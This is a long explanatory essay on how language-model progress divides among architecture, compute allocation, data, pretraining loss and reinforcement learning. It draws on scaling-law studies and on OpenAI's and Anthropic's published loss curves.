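| Network | Scaling exponent | Extra compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
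|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 1,700 times |
| 2017-style transformer | 0.089 | 2,400 times |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 31,000 times |

The curves for the two transformers are nearly parallel, so the newer components mostly shifted the curve and barely changed its slope. Taken literally, the 0.004 difference in slope would double the modern transformer's advantage over seven orders of magnitude, but Gundlach and colleagues treat the advantage as constant. Changing the optimiser also had little effect on the slope.

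The LSTM's curve is clearly flatter. At a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer, and at a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. The larger figure probably relies on extending the LSTM's fitted line. The largest LSTM used about 10¹⁷ FLOP (by the usual count of six operations per parameter per token), which was about 15 times what the transformer needed to reach the same loss. Even so, the transformer's advantage roughly doubled within the range of the experiment.

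### Extending the lines to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the training budget of 2023. They estimate that better methods had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3,360 since 2012. This is the product of

- 352 from replacing LSTMs with 2017-style transformers
- 3.7 from correcting how developers divide compute between model size and data
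- 2.6 from changes whose saving does not depend on scale.

The last factor is close to the product of 1.33, for newer components, and 2, which the researchers assume for mixture-of-experts models. On a log scale, the switch from LSTMs makes up 72% of the total, or 88% after the correction.

These figures come from the latest revision of the paper. An earlier version put the total at 6,930, and Gundlach and colleagues' 2026 ICML abstract still gives that figure. Forethought quotes a gain of 21,400 times by 2025, and MIT FutureTech's *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes 91% of the gains to changes that depend on scale. Both figures come from the earlier version, extended to a budget of 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimated total for 2023 fell by half between versions, but the same two changes dominate in both.

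The revised total equals progress of about 2.1 times a year, compared with the 2.7 that Epoch AI estimated from records of past models. Epoch AI's extrapolated total of 22,000 is 6.5 times as large as the revised one. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the difference. The two studies' estimates differ most on the transformer, which Epoch AI credited with a saving of only 7.2 times, using a formula that barely allowed the saving to grow.

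Progress was much slower for small models. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues can account for only a 76-fold saving in compute, even after adding published estimates for mixture of experts, data and tokenisers. Developers with large budgets gained far more from the same inventions.

The results can also be expressed as a delay. Multiplying 352 by 3.7 gives 1,300, so an LSTM would have needed about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a 2017-style transformer trained well with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. With training compute growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, that is a delay of about five years, and it would lengthen by about four months with each further year of growth. The factor of 2.6 for later changes corresponds to a delay of about eight months.

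On these figures, it was right to bet on a new architecture in 2016 and on enlarging the transformer in 2018, at least for pretraining loss. The delay also reflects only the number of operations, and without parallel processing, an LSTM training run of that size might have taken impractically long.

The budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP was well below the largest of its time, since GPT-3 had used 24 times as much in 2020. At GPT-3's compute, the same lines give the transformer an advantage of about 3,700 times instead of 1,300.

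### The corrected split between model size and data

The second large factor comes from dropping Kaplan and colleagues' advice to spend added compute mostly on model size. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Three ways of analysing the results gave similar answers.

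"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" traces the earlier advice partly to how Kaplan and colleagues set the learning rate. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, and a model does best when this schedule ends with the training run. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every model and took the results for short runs from partway through, when the learning rate was still too high. Short runs therefore looked worse than they would have with schedules of the right length. This made small compute budgets seem to require more data than they did, so the need for data seemed to grow more slowly with budget than it does. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the relation between compute and the best model size bends slightly at larger scales.

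Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice against DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher. It also took less compute to run.

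The table shows how far the two recommendations diverge as compute grows, using the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues apply to each.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Older advice | Newer advice | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 0.6 billion parameters, 26 billion tokens | 1.2 times |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion parameters, 43 billion tokens | 6 billion parameters, 370 billion tokens | 3.7 times |
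| 10²³ | 220 billion parameters, 75 billion tokens | 15 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 7 times |

At 10²⁰ FLOP, the two plans differ by only about a factor of two in model size and data, and either works well. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the older plan uses less than one token per parameter, and the shortage of data causes about 80% of the reducible loss.

Few developers followed the advice that closely, so the gain in practice was probably smaller than the calculated one. A model built strictly to the advice with GPT-3's compute would have used 11 times as much compute as it needed. The real GPT-3 used several times more data than the advice implied, and by the same formula a better-balanced model could have matched it with about a third of its compute. Epoch AI estimated that the correction was equivalent to 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress, which at its estimated rate would reduce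 the compute needed by a factor of 1.9 to 3.8.

The calculated savings also depend on fitted constants, which are less certain than the general advice to increase data and parameters at about the same rate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that other researchers have confirmed this advice, but it questions the specific values that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best number of tokens per parameter stays constant only if loss falls equally fast with parameters and with data. The constants behind the table do not quite meet this condition, so the best number they give rises from 40 tokens per parameter at 10²⁰ FLOP to 78 at 10²³, whereas developers usually quote 20.

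This correction made the existing architecture more productive, which helps the case for scaling. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes it as the repair of a single mistake, which developers can make only once. A forecaster who treats the saving as part of a steady yearly trend assumes that a comparable mistake remains to be found.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

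The largest networks in the experiments used 1 to 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Reaching 1.3 × 10²² FLOP means extending the transformer's line by about five orders of magnitude, and finding the LSTM's matching compute means extending its line by about eight. Small errors in the slopes produce very large errors in the estimates over ranges this large.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by changing the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction. When they kept the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total saving ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they kept the coefficient fixed, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but this method also changes the measured losses, so the narrower range is more informative. Changing the assumed irreducible loss had much less effect. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress in every case, so the experiments support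 the direction of the result much better than its size.

The LSTM's slope is the weakest part of the comparison, because researchers spent years learning to scale transformers and published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues took most of their LSTM settings from a strong 2017 recipe and checked some alternatives. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised the loss of one LSTM from 5.9 to 6.5. Two-layer networks did worse than one-layer networks at every size. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change the slope. They note that many people thought stochastic gradient descent was unsuitable for transformers until others found settings that made it nearly competitive.

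Very small networks may also have different slopes from large ones, because the table that stores a vector for each token in the vocabulary can hold most of their parameters. In the largest LSTM, this table holds about 19 million of the 20.5 million parameters, leaving little more than a million for the recurrent network itself. In the largest transformer, it holds less than half. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the table from their parameter counts because including it obscured the trend.

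Gundlach and colleagues used passages of only 128 tokens, which probably favoured the LSTM. In Kaplan and colleagues' passages of 1,024 tokens, LSTMs fell behind transformers only on the later tokens. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) found that removing context more than about 200 tokens back barely affected an LSTM's predictions. This weakness hardly mattered at 128 tokens, so the transformer's advantage would probably have been larger on longer passages.

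But if LSTMs do as well as transformers on early tokens, it is surprising that Gundlach and colleagues found a gap within 128 tokens. One possible explanation is that Kaplan and colleagues compared networks with the same number of parameters. An LSTM could match a transformer of its own size but need more training to do so. Another possible explanation is that Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with a method that lets them learn from connections across at most 32 tokens, while the transformers could learn from all 128. Training the LSTMs across all 128 tokens would show how much of the gap comes from the architecture.

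### Comparisons in text, speech and translation

The best evidence that architecture doesn't affect the slope comes from *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), which used about 50 years of processor time at Baidu to measure how error falls as training data grow. It compared LSTMs with recurrent highway networks, a quite different recurrent design, on samples of a collection of about a billion words. Both had a data exponent of 0.066. Four-layer LSTMs did about 1.5% worse than two-layer ones but improved at the same rate. In models that predict text one character at a time, switching to the Adam optimiser lowered the loss by about 5% and left the exponent nearly unchanged. Two speech recognition systems also shared an exponent.

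Hestness and colleagues concluded that better architectures shift the curve without making it steeper. This would favour scaling, because no new design would change how much a model gains from each increase in data. It would also let researchers choose between architectures using small data sets, which Gundlach and colleagues warn against.

The two sets of results are compatible, however. Hestness and colleagues did not test transformers, and all their language models were recurrent. They also measured how error falls with data, and two designs can share that exponent while improving at different rates with compute. For example, their two-layer and four-layer LSTMs had equal data exponents, but the best model size grew as the 0.69 power of the amount of data for the two-layer design and the 0.78 power for the four-layer one. If both designs make the same number of passes through the data,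 their compute exponents differ slightly, at 0.039 and 0.037. Gundlach and colleagues also cite work on translation by Bansal and others, who found little difference in the data exponent between transformers and hybrids of transformers and LSTMs. So the transformer's advantage may lie more in how it uses compute than in how much it learns from each example.

Speech provides the closest independent check. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021), Droppo and Elibol of Amazon trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next moments of recorded speech, using up to 23,000 hours of voice commands. The LSTMs were better at small sizes, but the transformers improved faster, with an exponent for compute of 0.197 compared with 0.167 for the LSTMs. Both curves approached the same irreducible loss, which supports Gundlach and colleagues' decision to use the same value of it for all their networks.

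In speech, the transformer's exponent was 1.18 times the LSTM's, a smaller difference than in text, where the 2017-style transformer's was 1.33 times. If the ratio in text were also 1.18 and the gap at 10¹⁶ FLOP stayed as measured, the total saving by 2023 would fall from 3,360 times to about 400. Droppo and Elibol also found that LSTMs work best with about one layer for every 256 units of width. Gundlach and colleagues' LSTMs were no wider than 384 units, so using a single layer was reasonable. A very large LSTM would need more layers, and a line fitted to single-layer networks may not describe it well. Even so, a second group found a steeper curve for transformers on different data, which makes it less likely that the result in text is an accident of tuning.

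Published results on translation suggest that the transformer already saved a lot of compute in 2017. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares training compute figures from the original transformer paper. The best earlier system for translating English into French had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the smaller transformer matched or beat it with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a 23-fold saving. A larger transformer used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and performed about as well as an earlier system that had used 1.2 × 10²¹, a 52-fold saving. The second saving is larger partly because that earlier system combined several networks, so the two figures do not show that the saving grew with compute. At the smaller transformer's training compute, the lines that Gundlach and colleagues fitted imply a roughly 90-fold saving over a plain LSTM. The earlier translation systems were better than plain LSTMs,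 so we would expect a smaller saving over them.

Sanderson and colleagues also trained small GPT-style models at two sizes. Changes that they expected to help at any scale, such as rotary encoding and layer normalisation, together cut the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. Changes that they expected to need large budgets hurt the smaller model and roughly broke even in the larger one. This fits the warning that small tests can lead researchers to reject methods that would work at scale. But two sizes are too few to estimate an exponent, and breaking even does not show that the methods would help larger models.

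Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, but the factor may depend on scale. Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold saving at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both, the saving grew with compute. Clark and others had earlier found that the benefit of adding experts shrank as models grew, but Hoffmann and colleagues note that Clark's team kept the amount of training data fixed, which may have hidden some of the benefit. If the more recent studies are right, developers have already made transformers scale better by modifying the architecture without replacing it.

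## Experiments on data as a source of progress

Better training data can reduce the compute a model needs without changing its architecture. This kind of progress doesn't fit neatly into either route, because it requires neither a larger model nor a successor to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues could not measure it because they trained all their networks on the same text.

### Old and new models on old and new text

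In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. His main example was Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but gets far better results. Millidge credited Qwen3's larger training set, which included many artificially generated mathematics problems, programs and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. He compared Qwen3 to a child whose parents have coached it for one exam since birth. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure web content, such as old forum posts, but benchmarks don't test for that.

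Millidge argued from experience, without measurements. He suggested training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute, and in September 2026 Patel and Han published such an experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public model recipe (an architecture with its optimiser and training settings) and a public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText (web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted) to UltraFineWeb, whose developers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model.

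Patel and Han trained combinations of these with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared scores on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks instead of losses, which are hard to compare between models trained on different text. The table gives the savings at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Compute saved | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
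| Training text | 12.0 times | 1.51 times |
| Both | about 15 times | 1.57 times |

If the two savings multiplied, the total would be 44 times instead of 15. Patel and Han consider the gains mostly independent, because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. The smaller total suggests that the gains overlap, or that converting scores into compute is unreliable at this scale.

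The experiment captured little of the benefit of the newer collections' size, because even OpenWebText had enough text for a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, such a run trains a model with about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText has about 9 billion. The 12-fold saving therefore comes mainly from the kind of text, and it depends on the benchmarks used. The Pile, a collection that includes biomedical papers, patents and legal opinions, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because such text helps little with everyday multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han expect benchmarks of coding or problem-solving to give very different figures.

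They also warn against concluding that work on models mattered less. GPT-3 used about 31,000 times as much compute as their largest runs, and many changes to models are valuable because they make large runs possible. For example, FlashAttention reduces the memory that attention needs, and newer normalisation methods keep training stable. Such changes may help little in a small run. Better data, though, may help large models less, since they have capacity to spare for poor text. The comparison also starts with GPT-2, so it leaves out the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

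Others objected to how Millidge separated data from algorithms. A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argued that artificial training data should count as algorithmic progress, because better algorithms produce it. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, learned Go from games it played against itself. The reader added that tasks for reinforcement learning were useless until developers had a method that could learn from them.

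One of Millidge's readers questioned whether his claim implied slower progress, arguing that companies can identify a valuable skill that models lack, build training data for it, and move on to the next, with AI doing more of the work each time. Millidge had become somewhat more pessimistic about timelines because a system that needs experts to demonstrate every skill seemed to lack the core learning ability of an AGI. Both could be right, since companies might automate many jobs by training models one skill at a time without having a general learner.

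### Can choosing data steepen the curve?

Patel and Han measured savings in small runs, which cannot show whether better data would change the scaling exponent. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) showed that, at least for images, choosing which training examples to keep can make error fall faster than any power law, which is a bigger improvement than a better exponent.

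Their theory concerns a perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Examples far from the boundary are easy and mostly redundant, while those near it are hard and show more precisely where it lies. It is best to keep the hard examples when data are plentiful. When data are scarce, the easy ones are better because the classifier has to learn the boundary's rough position first.

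If researchers always keep the same fraction of the examples, such as the hardest fifth, the error drops quickly at first but then settles into the same power law as before, falling in inverse proportion to the number of examples. To do better, they have to keep a smaller fraction as the pool of examples grows. Each example kept then continues to add new information, and the error falls at least exponentially with the number kept.

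Beating the power law by pruning data requires a nearly perfect ranking of the examples. Sorscher and colleagues ranked them with a preliminary classifier. If its boundary is tilted by 10 degrees from the true one, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further benefit, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46%. Beyond that limit, the error returns to a power law. The pool must also grow faster than the set of examples selected from it, so the method saves compute but needs more raw data.

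Sorscher and colleagues found that error fell faster than a power law over the range they tested on three standard image collections. But most methods for ranking images worked poorly on ImageNet, the largest of the three, and the best could discard only about 20% of its images without harm. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that rank examples by a score generally fail when they keep 30% or less of the data, and therefore cannot beat the power law.

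There seems to be no comparable result for large language models. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) reports gains from selecting web text for models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters. For a model with 1 billion parameters, training on the best 10% of the text raised average scores by 5.3 percentage points over training on a random selection. That gain is useful at a fixed model size, but it does not show that the advantage grows with scale. In the perceptron theory, keeping a fixed 10% of the data would leave the scaling exponent unchanged.

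### The supply of text

Larger training runs need more text as well as more compute. If parameters and data grow at the same rate, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text. Llama 4 Scout, from 2025, was trained on 40 trillion tokens, about 130 times as many as GPT-3. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 2 trillion parameters, which would take about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run with 100 times as much compute would need 400 trillion tokens.

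*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecasts that training sets will grow to about the size of the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Developers who run short of text can still enlarge their models, but the part of the loss that depends on data stops shrinking, so the total loss levels off however much compute they add. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) therefore proposes comparing methods by the loss they would reach with unlimited compute.

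The simplest way to stretch a fixed supply of training text is to repeat it. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), going through the same text up to four times lowers the loss almost as much as replacing the repeats with new text would. With many more repeats, models overfit, meaning they learn peculiarities of the training text that don't help with new text. Wang and Kanamori (2026) found in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* that the best number of repeats changes with model size. For a model with 520 million parameters, repeating a collection of text 8 times gave a lower loss than repeating it 16 times, and used fewer training tokens.

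*Pre-training under infinite compute* reduces overfitting with stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. It also improves results by ensembling, which combines the predictions of several separately trained models, and by training a new model partly on text that an earlier one generated. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) notes that existing advice for scarce data is worse than it could be because it keeps training settings the same at every scale. Developers can therefore still get more from the text they have, but ensembling and generating text both require extra compute.

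Artificial data can help too. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2025 experiment by Yang and others, who found pairs of related documents and trained a model to write one from the other. They mixed its output into the training data of models with 3 and 6 billion parameters. This worked better than repeating the original text, and gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much unique text would have brought. In 2026 Lee and others first trained a transformer on 160 million tokens from grids of cells that change according to random rules. It then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, apparently because the grids had trained it to infer hidden rules from context.

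These methods have limits. Rogers (2026) points out that artificial examples can teach a model the format of a summary or an answer, but the facts have to keep coming from people. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), developers have so far improved data mostly by filtering out poor text and paying experts to demonstrate what they know. Once the data are as good as the best human work, further improvement is harder because it has to come from AI that produces something better. Forethought does not expect progress to stop there, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and reinforcement learning can already produce data above the human level.

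Forethought thinks progress in 2025 would have been faster if there had been more good web text, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. The shortage of such text has so far weakened the case for simply enlarging text predictors more than the case for continuing with transformers.

### The gap between models and people

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is roughly 100,000 to a million times as many. Patel argues that models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and that sample efficiency, or how much a learner gains from each example, has improved little.

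Larger models do need less data to reach a given loss, but Patel calculates that even an infinitely large one would need only about ten times less. The calculation uses the law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

When a developer splits compute optimally between parameters and data, the parameter part of the loss, A/N^0.34, is 0.82 times the data part, B/D^0.28. Making N infinite removes the parameter part, so the data part can grow by a factor of 1.82 without changing the total. The data needed then fall by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Many leading models are trained on much more data than is optimal for their size, because smaller models are cheaper to run. For a model trained on 100 times the optimal amount, the same formula gives a reduction by a factor of about 140. This is still far too small to close the gap between models and people, which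 is why Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, published a week earlier, had argued the opposite. It says most comparisons are unfair because they compare people who have years of experience with networks that start from nothing. In one study, people finished a simple video game in under 2 minutes, but needed over 20 minutes when researchers disguised its ladders, monsters and other familiar objects. Children also learn from what they see. By the essay's estimate, a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as the largest open text collections contain.

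In reply to the argument about the senses, Patel says that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as others. He also doubts that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. He adds that an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers, whereas even a pretrained model needs a great many expert examples for each new skill.

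The earlier essay also notes that the brain has about 150 trillion synapses, some 15 times the rumoured number of parameters in Claude Mythos. If a synapse is equivalent to a parameter, then by the formula above the brain's larger size would reduce the data it needs by a factor of only about four. The essay attributes much of the remaining gap to methods that already exist in narrower settings. EfficientZero V2, for example, learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan, and its average score on a set of Atari games beat the human baseline after the equivalent of two hours of play. But people still did better on many of the games, and nobody has made such a system work across everything language models do.

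In a comment on that essay, Byrnes replied that no known general algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author agreed that some ideas were missing, but expected them to resemble current methods and require more compute.

Readers of Patel's essay questioned his use of loss. People are much worse than language models at predicting the next token, so a scaling law for that task may be a poor measure of human learning. A small reduction in loss might also make a model much better at learning new skills from a few examples. These objections weaken the calculation, but they don't explain why training a model in a new skill still takes so much data.

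One researcher replied that closing the gap might take $100 trillion of research, and that existing methods were already transformative. Patel agreed that laboratories should keep scaling what works. He argues in his essay that a company can afford to train a model very inefficiently because it spreads the cost over billions of uses. But he thinks many jobs regularly involve problems very different from anything in the training data, and that a method that learns more from each example would matter most for those.

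## What laboratories' own figures show

The leading laboratories measure the loss of every large model they train, but they kept the results secret until late 2026, so outsiders have had to study progress through published models and small training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic then published their results within two weeks of each other, mainly to argue about whether the industry should use loss as a safety limit. The figures also help show how much of recent progress came from better text prediction and how much from what developers did afterwards.

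### OpenAI's loss curve

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the first set of figures in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI measures loss after pretraining, on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and recent models have gone below 0.8. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from the same month reached 0.732, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). At these losses, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a 37% probability, and the unreleased model gives it 48%.

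Most of the fall in pretraining loss happened in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. It therefore fell about as much in the following nine months as it would have in five years at the old rate. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), Raschka took the figures as rare confirmation from a closed laboratory that pretraining still yields improvements.

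Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation. AI has already contributed to the design of the latest models, however, and he thinks it could bring a rush of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. He credits both larger training runs and better methods but does not say how much each contributed.

Hardware may explain some of the timing. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, predicted that by 2026 companies would have enough of NVIDIA's newer systems to easily serve models with many trillions of parameters. Until then, a laboratory could train a larger model than it could run cheaply for customers.

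Pachocki also argues that new abilities appear as loss falls. GPT-4 was good enough at reasoning in writing for OpenAI to develop that ability further. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts Pachocki's account but points out that everything about the models was improving at once, so the lower loss may not have caused those results. Pachocki says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A forecaster who extends the loss curve therefore still has to translate loss into abilities, the same problem Finnveden had in 2020.

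### How far to trust the curve

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who has written several critical essays on AI scaling, worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. A small sample makes tiny differences between models unreliable, but it is less likely to explain a fall of 0.14, because all the models predicted the same code and an unusual sample would affect all of them.

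OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for that. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer needs 10% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 1.01 per token instead of 0.91. The switch could therefore hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It would not explain why loss barely moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, or why it then fell, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

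Test data can also mislead. Pachocki says predicting code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on. The same problem could affect newer models to a lesser degree. If OpenAI increased the share of code in its training data in 2026, loss on code would fall faster than loss on ordinary text.

Microsoft provided one outside check by testing its own MAI-2 Base on the same sample, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer. The model got a loss of 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said this was close to the loss of the pretrained version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Because a second developer's model also scored well below GPT-4.5's 0.876, OpenAI's recent figures are less likely to result from a peculiarity of its own training data.

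Anthropic's figures give a milder picture. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, published the Claude models' losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in reply to Pachocki. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because each company uses its own data and units.

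机器之心's own numbers suggest a smaller change in Anthropic's curve than the sharp 2026 fall it describes. Loss fell from 0.313 to 0.279 in the 23 months between Claude 1 (March 2023) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), then to 0.237 in the 21 months to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Loss therefore fell about a third faster per month in the second period. Counting an unreleased model from the same November, with a loss of 0.225, makes the fall 1.7 times as fast, still far below OpenAI's factor of seven. OpenAI's long flat stretch and sudden fall may partly reflect when it chose to train larger models.

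### GPT-4.5 as a test of enlargement

Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of Ho and colleagues' work on combining benchmarks. The table gives the figures for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Year | Loss after pretraining | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
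| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a public test of scaling pretraining alone. OpenAI pretrained it with far more compute than GPT-4 (about ten times as much, by a common outside estimate) and did not train it to reason at length. It scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, so scaling helped. But o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o and o3 scored 22 points higher, with almost no change in loss.

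Claude shows the same pattern. The 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 versions of Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. The larger increase came with 3.7, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, so comparisons within one company are more reliable than comparisons between the two. The scores also can't be compared with Epoch AI's public ones, because Anthropic uses mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on an Anthropic model card.

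Many people took GPT-4.5 as a sign that scaling had stopped working. Before its release, *The Information* had reported that OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4 improved on it much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and saw this as "a big disaster".

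The loss also fell by less than one might expect. If GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4o's compute, and the scaling exponent was the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for modern transformers, the reducible loss should have fallen by 19%. The loss fell by 0.028. For that to be 19% of GPT-4o's reducible loss, the reducible loss would have to be about 0.145 and the irreducible loss about 0.76. OpenAI's unreleased model already has a loss below this irreducible level, so something in the calculation is wrong. GPT-4.5 may have had a smaller advantage in compute, or OpenAI may have used it less efficiently. Scaling may also reduce loss less on OpenAI's code than on the web text in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

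The comparison with o3 somewhat understates the benefit of enlarging models. According to the comment on training scaling laws, GPT-4.5 did not get the full benefit of reinforcement learning, so it looked weak next to smaller models that did. In early 2025, a laboratory that could do only one of the two gained more from reinforcement learning than from enlarging its model, but laboratories could do both, and later models combined them.

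Larger models also helped improve smaller ones in ways that public releases don't show. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by Understanding AI, reported that Anthropic finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and found that it had scaled as expected, but didn't release it, instead using it to generate training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge that model's answers. Selling the larger model made less sense because Anthropic then charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Sonnet. If SemiAnalysis was right, part of Sonnet's improvement at a constant loss came from training a larger model.

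### How reinforcement learning and longer reasoning scale

Reinforcement learning for reasoning uses problems whose answers a program can check. Training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely, and over many problems the model learns to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Developers can use more compute to extend this training or to let the finished model reason for longer on each question.

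Training models to reason through reinforcement learning is a third route to AGI, since it needs neither a larger pretrained model nor a successor to the transformer. It is still a form of scaling. Dario Amodei, quoted in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, says developers scaled pretraining until 2023 and have scaled reinforcement learning as well since 2024. The method's advantage may also depend on scale. Pachocki says OpenAI began training models to reason because GPT-4 could already use written reasoning productively. A much weaker model would rarely have solved hard problems, leaving few successes to reward.

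Ord has estimated how fast the returns to reinforcement learning diminish, using two charts that OpenAI published for an early reasoning model. Both plotted accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, against the logarithm of compute. One varied how long the model reasoned and the other varied the amount of reinforcement learning. Giving the model 100 times as long to reason raised its accuracy from about 20% to about 80%. The line for reinforcement learning was half as steep, so the same gain there would take 10,000 times the compute.

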